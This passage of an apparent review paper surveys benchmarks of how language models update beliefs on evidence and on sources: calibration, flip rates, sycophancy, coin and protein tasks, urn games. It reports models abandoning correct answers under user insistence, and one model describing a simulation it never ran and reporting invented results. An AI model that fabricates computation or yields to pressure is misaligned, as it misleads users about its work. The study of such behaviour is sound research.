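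One remedy is to require calibration separately for each body of evidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) requires a model's confidence to match its chance of answering correctly with the evidence it has, and to change whenever new evidence changes that chance. The first-ball player fails this test because he still says "75 percent" after a red ball and then a blue one, when he is right only half the time. In a constructed world where the confidence refers to a fixed hypothesis, calibration for every possible body of evidence amounts to matching the reference posterior. For natural tasks such as medical diagnosis, Li and colleagues have to estimate the target from how often the model succeeds.

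Filbry and colleagues also use the true answer, but to measure how much bad updating hurts a model's accuracy. They let a perfect reasoner choose its own experiments, then subtract the model's probability for the true protein class from the perfect reasoner's. A model that becomes too confident after one experiment may happen to be right and score higher than the perfect reasoner, so the gap is informative only when averaged over many runs.

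### Flip rates

When a source contradicts the model, the simplest score is the flip rate, the share of trials in which the model changes its answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses it as the sycophancy rate. SycEval's overall sycophancy rate counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one or from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts a model as sycophantic when it corrects a mistake after a valid challenge, although SycEval also reports the two kinds of change separately.

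Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, split the flip rate into four by comparing a model's answer to a bare question with its answer when the prompt adds a user's opinion:

| | The user suggests a wrong answer | The user suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers that turn wrong | Sycophancy rate | Regression rate |
| Share of wrong answers that turn right | Self-correction rate | Correction rate |

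Among the 14 models that Seo and colleagues tested, the sycophancy rate fell as model size increased, but the self-correction rate showed no consistent trend. A single flip rate would have combined the two and hidden this difference.

These four rates score a change against the correct answer, which works for trivia questions but can still give an update the wrong score. An answer with a prior strength of 0.8 is wrong one time in five. If a source with a reliability of 0.55 names the right answer in one of those cases, a good reasoner keeps the wrong one, and the correction rate counts this as a failure.

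A flip rate is nearly meaningless by itself when the correct action depends on prior strength. Suppose a source with a reliability of 0.75 contradicts the model on 100 problems, half with a prior strength of 0.7 and half with 0.8. A perfect model changes its answer on the first half and keeps it on the second, so its flip rate is 50 percent. A model that decides at random also has an expected rate of 50 percent, and so does a model that gets every problem wrong by changing only the answers it should keep.

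### Scoring resistance and updating together

If a test includes only pressure, the correct flip rate is zero, which a model can achieve by never changing its answer. Yang and Yeung therefore report two scores in *Resist and Update*. The resist score is the share of pressure trials in which the model keeps the answer it gave without pressure. The update score is the share of evidence trials in which its answer follows the revised posterior. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B only to resist, it had a perfect sycophancy rate, scoring 1.00 on resistance to new wordings of the pressure, but it scored 0.01 on updating.

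Two scores still leave a gap, because a model may learn to ignore bare assertions and follow anyone who states a reliability, however low. The reject score in *Resist, Update, Reject* covers this case with a null source:

| Policy | Resist | Update | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follow every source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follow any source that states a reliability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
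| Follow Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the three scores would bring back the original problem, because a model that never changes its answer would average 0.67, the same as one that resists pressure perfectly but believes every stated source.

### Scores over the grid of reliabilities and priors

The three scores test only clear cases. For the cases in between, Yang and Yeung use decision accuracy. This is the share of problems, across the grid of stated reliability $r$ and prior strength $p$, in which the model keeps or changes its answer as the rule requires. If all 24 cells of their training grid are equally common, a model that never changes its answer scores 58 percent, so a useful score must be well above zero.

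Decision accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Keeping the original answer at $p$ = 0.6 and $r$ = 0.95 gives a 7 percent chance of being right, compared with 93 percent for switching. The same mistake at $p$ = 0.7 and $r$ = 0.8 gives a 37 percent chance, compared with 63 percent. Mu and colleagues' efficiency measure accounts for how bad each mistake is by dividing a decision-maker's chance of being right by a perfect reasoner's chance.

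On the same grid, always changing the answer has lower accuracy than never changing it (42 percent against 58) but higher efficiency (73 percent against 69). The accuracy figures differ only because of the benchmark's rule for the four tied cells, whereas efficiency does not penalize either choice in a tie.

Monotonicity means that a model becomes more likely to change its answer as $r$ rises while $p$ stays fixed. Yang and Yeung count violations, where the flip rate falls as reliability rises, and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between reliability and flipping. A correlation below one doesn't necessarily indicate a flaw. Because each answer either changes or doesn't, even a perfect model scores only about 0.74 if the tester pools single answers from all 24 cells. A model can also have no violations without using the prior, for example if it changes its answer whenever $r$ reaches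 0.9.

The estimated switching threshold, $r^*(p)$, is the value of $r$ at which the flip rate crosses 50 percent. It does test for the prior, and for a perfect model it should equal the prior strength, $p$. If $p$ is 0.7 and a model changes its answer 30 percent of the time at $r$ = 0.7 and 70 percent of the time at $r$ = 0.8, linear interpolation puts the threshold at 0.75. A perfect model, which never changes its answer at 0.7 and always does at 0.8, gets the same estimate. The threshold therefore doesn't show how sharply a model switches, and on a grid this coarse even a perfect model can look 0.05 too cautious.

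## How models update on evidence that comes from no one in particular

Sycophancy can't explain a model's errors on evidence from a coin, a list of film ratings or a laboratory instrument, because none of these has an opinion to defer to. Tests that use such evidence therefore provide a baseline for judging how models respond to people. Most models that answer immediately miss the reference posterior by a wide margin, some because they update too little and others apparently because they update too much. Models that reason in writing first do far better, at least when the prompt states the whole rule.

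### Coin flips

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put sequences of flips from a biased coin into the prompt. According to Samanta and colleagues, the models' predictions approached the exact posterior once there were enough flips, and the remaining error came from the models' priors rather than from how they updated. *Same Answer, Different Future* cites the same work for the finding that flips shown in the prompt affect a model's next-flip probabilities more than a sentence stating the coin's bias does.

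Samanta and colleagues got less favourable results from seven open models, Meta's Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. With one flip per message, the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. The larger models distinguished the three coins (25, 50 and 75 percent heads) more clearly, but their estimates frequently went towards 0 or 1 when the reference was far from either. The smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to one half.

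The 8-billion-parameter Llama had average errors of 24.9, 12.1 and 6.6 percentage points on the three coins. The largest is no better than the error from answering "one half" every time. The 25 percent and 75 percent coins are mirror images, so a model that treated heads and tails alike should do about equally well on both, yet all three errors differ by more than two standard errors. A preference for the word "heads" would remain after swapping the answer letters, which only removes a preference for "A".

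The prior's influence has mostly faded after a hundred flips, so errors that persist that long are hard to blame on it. A reasoner who saw 75 heads in 100 flips would put the chance of heads at 0.6 only if their prior were worth another 150 flips, half of them heads. They would reach 0.95 only if they had almost ruled out moderate biases before the first flip.

The larger models' apparent over-updating is easier to explain, since the prompt "Predict the next flip" may have led them to bet on the likelier side. *Same Answer, Different Future* provides some evidence for this, because it measured both the probability of the next outcome and an estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses. Gemma-3-27B's next-outcome probabilities were almost all close to 0 or 1. But when Qwen3.8-27B gave an estimate after 64 flips, the estimate rose by 0.97 points for every point in the observed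 share of heads, which is the slope that a flat prior implies (64/66). Qwen3-32B's slope was 0.59, so it under-updated. Samanta and colleagues didn't test these models, so the comparison is only suggestive, and it remains unclear whether large models over-update on coins or just bet on the likelier side.

### Viewer types and film ratings

In the film task, a model identifies a user's type and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the total variation distance between each answer and the reference, using neutral labels instead of titles and genres. In percentage points, where 0 is a perfect match, the average distances were:

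| Model | Viewer type | Film rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

Samanta and colleagues observe that a lower distance for the type doesn't consistently go with a lower distance for the rating. The table suggests an inverse relationship. The models that were best at identifying the user were among the worst at predicting the rating, and the rank correlation between the two distances is −0.79.

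Part of the error in the ratings arises because the prompt leaves out information about the film. But every model lacked this information, so its absence can't explain why the larger models did worse.

A more likely explanation is that larger models put most of their probability on one rating. Suppose the reference gives one to five stars probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. A model that has learned nothing about the user and spreads its probability evenly is 25 points from the reference, close to the smallest Llama's score. A model that is certain of four stars, the most probable rating, is 65 points away, about the same as Qwen2.5 32B. The order reverses if we compare average ratings. The reference average is 3.65 stars, so the certain model is off by 0.35 stars and the even one by 0.65.

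This explanation fits the other measurements. The error in the average predicted rating generally fell or levelled off as more ratings arrived, so the models were using the history to some extent. Before asking for the rating, Samanta and colleagues also told each model which type it had judged most likely. This should have helped a lot if the model had identified the type but failed to use it. The gains were modest and uneven, as one would expect if the missing information about the film was the bigger obstacle. Averaging a model's predictions over all four types, weighted by the probability it gave each type, made almost no difference.

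The scores for viewer type are easier to interpret but also need a baseline. If the reference gives one type a probability of 90 percent, a model that splits its probability evenly over the four types is 65 points away from it, so a distance of 61 is weak evidence that a model has inferred anything. The larger models clearly inferred something, since the probability they gave the true type rose as ratings accumulated, though it never got as high as the reference's.

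### Proteins, reasoning and code

None of the models in the coin and film tests reasoned in writing before answering. Filbry and colleagues varied whether models did so in the 40 runs of ProteinWorld. Five models answered directly: Qwen2.5-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4, and the more recent Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-35B. The three more recent models then repeated the task with reasoning switched on.

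Without reasoning, every model was far from the reference after only a few experiments, even in the simple version. In the example with Xylocorein and Nebulase, where the correct probabilities are 0.967 and 0.033, Gemma-4-31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the classes correctly and ruled out the two impossible ones, but it gave odds of 1.8 to 1 where the evidence supported 29 to 1. On the log-odds scale it moved about 17 percent of the correct distance, about as far as the most cautious of Edwards's washer-stacking students. Filbry and colleagues found this pattern of correct order but wrong amounts in the stronger models, while the weaker ones did no better than chance.

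These errors made the protein much harder to identify. By the end of the runs, every model that answered directly gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a perfect reasoner that chose its own experiments did.

Reasoning nearly eliminated the error in the simple version. The average divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments there were, and Gemma-4-31B gave the true class as much probability as the perfect reasoner did throughout. In the Xylocorein example, it got all four probabilities right to three decimal places. In its written working, it listed the classes and the measured value, calculated the height of each bell curve step by step, and then applied Bayes' rule. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic slips, or cases where a model ran out of space before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Models ran out of space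 partly because they often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

The hard version requires an average over many simulated proteins, which no model can calculate exactly by hand. Filbry and colleagues show what Gemini 2.5 Pro did with one such problem under three conditions:

| Class | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
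| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly, identified that the integral had no exact solution, and chose Monte Carlo simulation. It had no way to run the simulation, but it described the sampling anyway and reported a result as if it had. That result put 85 percent of the probability on a class whose correct probability was 26 percent. This is worse than an ordinary mistake because the correct description of the method gives readers a reason to trust the numbers.

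When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it approximated instead. One experiment had returned "no", which is more likely if an attribute called the torsion index is positive. Gemini reasoned that Luminase and Somatoplexin almost always have a negative index and gave both a probability of zero. Noise in the experiment itself explains this mistake better than Filbry and colleagues' suggestion that the index varies enough to change sign. Their explanation can't be right for Luminase, whose average of −0.59 is five standard deviations below zero. Under the stated rule, a Luminase protein returns "no" about one time in ten and a Somatoplexin protein about one time in six, so the result counts against both classes without excluding either.

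Which of these two answers looks worse depends on the score. The approximation is closer to the reference than the invented simulation is in total variation (0.42 against 0.59), but its forward KL divergence is higher (about 4.9 nats against 1.1) because forward KL heavily penalizes the two zeros.

Once Gemini could run Python, it ran the simulation and gave an answer that almost matched the reference. Across the 40 runs of the hard version, code brought the average divergence close to zero, and Gemini identified the true class as well as the perfect reasoner did. Gemini therefore already had the right method but couldn't carry it out without code. Only Gemini was given the code tool, so other models may improve by a different amount. Not every model invents simulation output, either. When Gemma-4-31B faced a hard problem without code, it recognized that it couldn't run a simulation and went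 straight to an approximation.

### Judging lengths and distances

In ProteinWorld, the model is told exactly how informative each result is. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses tasks that don't provide this information. Its benchmark, BayesBench, is distinct from Samanta and colleagues' benchmark of the same name and adapts experiments on human perception. A model judges the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, or the duration of a transcribed conversation. The first three tasks come as text, as an image or as both. Ma and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. They turned reasoning off where they could. GPT-5 Mini didn't allow this, so they set its reasoning to the lowest level.

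People doing such tasks tend to pull their answers towards the middle of the range they have recently seen. This is sensible if perception is noisy. When the prior and the perceptual errors are both normally distributed, the best estimate is a weighted average of what the observer perceives, $x$, and the prior mean, $\mu$:

$$\text{estimate}=(1-w)\,x+w\,\mu,\qquad w=\frac{\tau_{\text{prior}}}{\tau_{\text{prior}}+\tau_x}$$

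Here $\tau$ is precision, which is one divided by the variance. Noisier perception means a smaller $\tau_x$, so the prior should get more weight. But the noise in a model's perception is unknown, so there is no way to calculate a reference posterior for a single answer. Ma and colleagues instead estimate $w$ from the answers, then check whether it rises when it should.

Five changes to the tasks should increase the weight of the prior, $w$. Two blur the images, one by a constant amount and the other by increasing amounts, and a third lengthens the history of past trials. The last two change the instructions, one by stating the range of recent values and the other by telling the model that the data are noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. A rise in $w$ scores +1 and a fall scores −1, so the score for each task runs from −5 to 5. Across the three tasks that use images,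 GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9 out of a possible 15, Llama-4 Maverick 10.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.7. More accurate models generally scored higher.

This score is much weaker evidence of Bayesian updating than a small distance from a reference posterior. It records only the direction of the change, so a model that shifted its weights far too much could get a perfect score, and a change of zero also counts as correct. One of the five changes is an instruction to act like a Bayesian, so a rise in that case may only show that the model followed the instruction. Models also moved towards a stated range when the researchers deliberately made it misleading, and their errors grew.

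The tests that combine text and images are more informative, because we can use the error in each format to work out how much weight it should get. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variances. In the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's error was about 1 percent of the error from always guessing the middle of the range when it had only the text, and about 20 percent when it had only the image. The error from the text was therefore a twentieth as large, so the text should have received about 400 times as much weight. A nearly perfect reasoner would almost ignore the picture, but it still affected GPT-5 Mini's answer. Ma and colleagues attribute the model's success with the text to its reasoning, which they couldn't turn off. If so, that reasoning was enough to calculate a distance from a written path but not to recognize that the picture added little information.

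When given both formats together, Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best weighted average of its answers to each format alone, so the "Bayes-optimal" benchmark in this study isn't an upper limit. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a weighted average is the best possible combination only under special assumptions, such as normally distributed errors.

### How much evidence stands behind an answer

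*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures a belief's weight as the number of new coin flips the belief is worth. It tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. The prompt presents 64 flips either as a record of every outcome or as a summary that counts heads and tails. Both carry the same information, so the model's belief should be worth 64 flips in either case.

In the most direct test, the researchers paired records with summaries that led a model to estimates within 0.02 of each other, then added the same 16 flips to both. In five of the six models they ran locally, the two estimates then moved by different amounts. Four models' estimates moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record, as though the summary contained less evidence. Qwen3.8-27B's estimate moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary.

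The weight also depended on the question. The models answered either "how many heads do you expect in the next hundred tosses?" or "how probable is heads on the next toss?", which have the same correct answer once we divide the first by a hundred. For five of the larger models, the 64 flips were worth:

| Model | Record, hundred tosses | Summary, hundred tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
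|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

No model consistently gave the evidence a weight close to 64 flips. The nine models treated a record as worth 20 to 53 flips and a summary as worth 9 to 151. Larger models made better estimates in the coin and film tests, but here they were no better at estimating how much evidence an estimate rests on. The largest were no closer to 64 than the 8-billion-parameter models, although they did give the record and the summary similar weights on the next-toss question.

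The layout of the text also affected the models' predictions. When the researchers wrote 16 new flips on the same line as an earlier record of 64, next-outcome predictions should have responded with a slope of 16/82, or about 0.20. Qwen3.8-27B's slope was 0.18, but Qwen3-8B's was 0.08 and Llama-3.1-8B's was zero. The same flips had a much larger effect when they were on their own line. Stating them as a count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as writing them out.

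In the study's reported-source condition, a source whose past reports were accurate 95 or 55 percent of the time states how probable heads is. On the hundred-toss question, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the source for its unreliability and abandoned the source's figure once the flips contradicted it, as the reference calculation does. Llama-3.1-8B treated the figure as fixed, even after 16 contrary flips, while the other five local models revised it as if it were worth between 11 and 288 flips of evidence. The choice of question shouldn't affect how much weight the source gets, but on the next-toss question Llama-3.1-8B did revise the figure, treating it as worth 54 flips, and the other models gave it 3 to 29 times less weight than on the hundred-toss question.

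*Same Answer, Different Future* proposes that models re-estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer from the text each time they respond, rather than storing it. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B supports this. When the researchers blocked later parts of the model's processing from accessing the first 48 of 64 flips, the record kept only 0.34 of its effect on the prediction and 0.29 of its weight. The model had already processed the last 16 flips with the first 48 available, so a running tally could have survived the block, but little of one did.

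Adding a steering vector, a pattern applied to a model's internal activations, also changed predictions directly. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, it could make a short record produce the prediction of a different record. After sixteen new flips, at most 12 percent of this change remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, whereas 42 and 43 percent of the differences between real records remained. An irrelevant passage of the same length left the change in place, so the flips themselves reduced it. Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, kept 40 percent of the change, so the results don't support a general claim that beliefs without text behind them are fragile.

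Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B gave the evidence almost the correct weight when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 flips were then worth 58 to 67, whether the models saw a summary or the full record. Among the closed models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. These results show that not all current models fail to weigh evidence correctly. But the researchers saw only the closed models' replies, so they can't tell whether the correct weights came from a calculation made before the reply.

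### Calculating a posterior and updating a belief

When a reasoning model reports the correct posterior for a claim about a protein, it may have updated its belief about the protein, or it may only have solved a probability exercise, which requires no beliefs about proteins.

ProteinWorld can't separate these possibilities, because every prompt contains the original prior and all the results so far. A model could redo the whole calculation each time, without using its previous answer, and get a perfect score. The low divergence after six experiments therefore shows that a model can multiply six likelihoods, but not that it can carry a belief from one experiment to the next.

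In the coin experiments, when models miscounted the flips in their reasoning, their answers followed the wrong total. This is evidence that the written calculation determines the answer. *Same Answer, Different Future* therefore treats a reasoned answer as a belief about the written count, and uses answers without reasoning for its main measurements. On this view, reasoning gives the model a number it didn't have before, rather than revealing a well-formed belief it couldn't express.

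But people can believe a probability they have calculated. A doctor may work out on paper that a positive test leaves a 10 percent chance of disease, then believe the figure and act on it. Whether she has updated depends on how she uses the figure afterwards, for instance whether it affects her choice of treatment and whether she still relies on it after throwing the paper away. ProteinWorld tests part of this, because the model's current beliefs determine its next experiment, and that choice affects how quickly it finds the right class. Gemma-4-31B found it about as quickly as the perfect reasoner. The test doesn't check whether the model still relies on its conclusions once its written calculations are removed.

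Some evidence also suggests that models update without an explicit calculation. Qwen3.8-27B's direct estimates followed the share of heads in 64 flips almost perfectly, but it counted the heads correctly only 7 percent of the time when asked, so it can't have been dividing a correct count by 64. The models in the magnitude tasks also adjusted to noise without being given a probability, although the evidence there is mostly about the direction of the adjustment. When models answer directly, they don't seem to have a reliable way to determine how firmly to hold the estimate, which reasoning provided in the coin task.

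The distinction makes little difference for many purposes. A laboratory that knows the likelihoods needs the right posterior, and it can let a model reason or run code whenever a result comes in. The distinction matters for predicting how a model will behave in ordinary conversation, where it has to estimate how much weight a piece of evidence deserves. Success at the simple ProteinWorld task is weak evidence of how well a model does this, because the prompt already specifies the weight.

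Two changes to ProteinWorld would provide better evidence. The designers could replace the table of distributions with a few dozen labelled proteins, so that the model had to learn from examples what each result meant. They could also delete the earlier results and the model's working after each answer, leaving only the posterior it reported and the rule for the next experiment. In the simple version, the model could still update correctly, because the results of different experiments are independent once the class is known, so the posterior after one result can serve as the prior for the next. If a model ignored its earlier answer and started again from even odds, the error would show in the posterior it reported after the next result.

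## How models update when someone tells them something

Small open models change their answers when almost any source disagrees with them, even one that the prompt describes as right only half the time. Frontier models respond more to how credible a source looks, but most tests of them have no reference posterior and so can't show whether the models give credibility the right weight.

### Small models on the witness benchmark

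In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung ran the Bayesian-witness problems on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B before training or altering either model. With 600 problems, the models changed their first answers at these rates:

| Change to the problem | 7B | 3B | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New writing style, or new prestige | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| User insists on the other answer | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0 |
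| Evidence now favours the other answer | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Evidence changes and user insists | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Reliable source agrees | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Reliable source disagrees | 0.60 | 0.92 | Depends on *p* and *r* |
| Null source disagrees | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0 |

The smaller model's rate of 0.92 is probably the highest it could have reached. Its first answer was right on 92 percent of problems, and on the other 8 percent it had already given the opposing source's answer, so it had nothing to change. Consistent with this, the models changed 2 and 9 percent of their answers after the agreeing source, close to the shares they had first got wrong (2 and 8 percent). Qwen2.5-3B therefore seems to have adopted whichever answer it was given last, so its high score on reversed evidence does not show that it can weigh evidence.

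The 7B model updated its beliefs in response to the null source on 54 percent of the problems, and every one of those updates was a mistake.

Responses to the reliable source are harder to score, because the correct response depends on the strength of the prior. If the source is more reliable than the cues on 60 percent of the problems, a perfect reasoner would also change 60 percent of its answers. Yang and Yeung's overall rate doesn't separate the problems by prior strength, so we can't tell from it how many of the 7B model's changes were right.

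Comparing the two sources still shows that the models made mistakes. For a perfect reasoner, the gap between the two flip rates would equal the share of problems on which the reliable source outweighs the cues. The gap was 0.06 for the 7B model and zero for the 3B model. If the true share is large, the models barely used the stated reliability. If it is close to zero, a small gap is correct, but nearly every change after the reliable source spoke was a mistake. We would need the prior strengths to know which is the case. The 7B model's gap is also uncertain, since 0.06 is only about two standard errors if each rate comes from 600 separate problems.

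The 7B model's confidence also moved by the wrong amounts. It shifted by 0.14 on average after the null source, which should not have changed it, and by 0.08 after the reliable source disagreed. When a reliable source agreed, it shifted by only 0.03 and finished 0.15 from the reference posterior. For comparison, agreement from a source with a reliability of 0.8 should raise a probability of 0.8 to 0.94. Some of the error was already in the model's first reports.

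An insistent user with no stated reliability changed the 7B model's answer 77 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a reliable source. Yang and Yeung found a similar weakness on ordinary multiple-choice questions from Sharma and colleagues' SycophancyEval test set. Insistence without evidence changed 58 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, 82 percent of Mistral-7B's and 90 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's. When the models started with a wrong answer and received a reliable correction while the user pushed a different wrong option, they accepted the correction 62, 57 and 73 percent of the time, respectively.

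### An urn game for frontier models

All of these models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. No published study seems to have run a benchmark with stated reliabilities and calculated posteriors on the frontier models of 2026. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but the prompt for its urn game does not state the reliability.

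The model is given the contents of both urns, the prior, and the colour of one chip drawn from one of them. Another participant draws a second chip from the same urn and announces its colour. The announcement is true 80 percent of the time, but the model is not told this. The model calculates a posterior from its own chip, states how reliable it estimates the participant to be, and then combines the two.

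Let $c$ be the share of the majority colour in each urn and $r$ the reporter's reliability. The reporter announces the majority colour either by drawing it and telling the truth or by drawing the other colour and misreporting it, so the likelihood ratio of a report is

$$\frac{cr+(1-c)(1-r)}{1-cr-(1-c)(1-r)}$$

With 70–30 urns and a reliability of 0.8, this is about 1.6, the same figure as for the bookbag participant who doubted the experimenter's draws. If the prior is even, the model's own chip is red and the reporter announces blue, the correct final belief depends on the reliability as follows:

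| Reliability assigned to the reporter | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the mostly red urn | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Arnold and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and reasoning effort, with 660 sessions for each. In nine of them, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding, given the reliability they had chosen. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the study, whose final log-odds were off by more than 0.25 in a fifth of its sessions. The other models would probably do well on a task that stated the reliability, at least if the prompt laid out the steps as the one in this study does. The results don't show whether they would do the same calculation unprompted in a conversation.

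The models disagreed widely about how reliable the reporter was. Claude Opus 5 never chose 0.5 and averaged around 0.9. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger of two OpenAI models, chose exactly 0.5 in 33 to 39 percent of sessions and complete trust in nearly all the rest. Haiku 4.5 chose 0.5 in 73 percent of sessions. Hardly any session in any configuration produced a figure between 0.5 and 0.6, so Arnold and colleagues treat 0.5 as a separate decision not to assess the reporter, which means ignoring the report.

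Choosing 0.5 has some justification, because a flat prior over the reporter's reliability has an average of 0.5, as it does for the coin of unknown bias. But a flat prior is a poor assumption about people, because it implies that reporters who are usually wrong are as common as reporters who are usually right. The true figure of 0.8 can't be worked out from the prompt either, so a model that happens to choose it should get no special credit.

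A model's choice is harder to justify if it depends on irrelevant facts about the reporter. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, chose 0.5 for 46 percent of reporters described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white, although the chips and reports were the same. When it assessed the reporters, it trusted the Black ones slightly more (0.85 against 0.81). Models also discarded reports more often when given descriptions of the reporter such as left-handed or tall.

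Luna, running at low effort, did worse when Arnold and colleagues warned it that the reporter's statements "are not always accurate", which is true of a source with a reliability of 0.8. In the sessions where it still assessed the reporter, Luna's average trust in the reporter fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of statements it discarded rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black reporters and from 13 to 37 percent for white reporters.

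### Learning reliability from a record

With a track record, a model can estimate a reporter's reliability instead of guessing it. In a longer version of the urn game, Arnold and colleagues scored the reliability that models stated over twelve rounds, revealing after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's figure rose from 0.51 to 0.76, whether the reporter was Black or white. This closely matches the formula for a coin of unknown bias. Before the twelfth round the model has seen eleven reports, of which 8.8 are true on average, so the formula gives (1 + 8.8)/(2 + 11), or about 0.75. Opus 5 started at about 0.8 to 0.9 and reached a similar figure by lowering its estimate as false reports came in.

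Scoring without revealing the truth had the opposite effect on Luna, which then chose 0.5 in at least 97 percent of first rounds. The score is one minus the squared error, so with a reporter who is right 80 percent of the time, choosing 0.5 always scores 0.75, while trusting the reporter completely averages 0.80 and giving the correct probability averages 0.84.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, put a complete record in the prompt. Two people in an invented village forecast the river level for twenty weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each then endorsed new forecasts, as well as explanations of village events that nobody could check. A recurring fever, for example, came either from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. The models rated each claim from 0 to 100, and the table shows how much higher they rated it when the better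 forecaster endorsed it:

| Model | New river forecast | Hidden natural cause | Spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Guan doesn't calculate a posterior, but the river forecasts allow a rough estimate. With a flat prior, a record of 18 out of 20 gives a reliability of 19/22, or 0.86, and a record of 10 out of 20 gives 0.5. The gap between the two forecasters should then be 36 points if both river levels are equally likely, 24 if the forecast level occurs 70 percent of the time, and 43 if it occurs 30 percent of the time. Four models have gaps within that range, while GPT-5 and Llama have smaller ones. GPT-5 may have misread the log. When asked how many forecasts the better forecaster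 had got right, it answered 14.25 on average, which would justify the 19-point gap it showed.

We can't calculate how far a forecaster's record should carry over to other subjects, since someone skilled at reading a river may or may not know about fevers. Five of the six models applied a good part of the record to claims about natural causes and almost none of it to claims about spirits. The low starting ratings for spirits (0 to 7) don't fully explain this, because applying the record in full would raise a claim from 5 percent to 25 percent. The models also trusted the better forecaster less about natural causes if he said that a river spirit gave him his forecasts, which reduced his advantage there by 5 to 18 points.

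### Wrong answers from users, experts and tools

Shapira and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model picked as most plausible. They kept the option the same and varied its source, which was the user, a friend of the user, an expert, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the tested model had to call.

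Every kind of source led models to adopt wrong answers. Credible sources such as experts, references and tools did so far more often than users, and users did so more often than unnamed third parties. For most models, a user's claim that a tool had returned an answer was nearly as persuasive as the tool itself. Models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20, 50 or 90 percent). When a user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the credible source's option.

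These results suggest that frontier models respond to a source's reliability in the right direction. They don't show that the models respond by the right amount, because the questions have no calculated posterior. Nobody knows what probability a model gave each option beforehand, or which wrong options a source tends to choose.

The missing information, how the source's errors are spread over the wrong options, can decide whether the model should change its answer. Suppose a model gives its answer to a ten-option question a probability of 0.8 and the runner-up 0.1. It is then told that a source that is right half the time endorses the runner-up. If the source's errors fall evenly on the nine wrong options, the runner-up should rise to 0.50 and the original answer should fall to 0.44, so the model should switch. But a source that errs may well choose a tempting option. If half of its errors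 land on the runner-up, the original answer should fall only to 0.73, and the model should keep it even though the prompt states the same accuracy.

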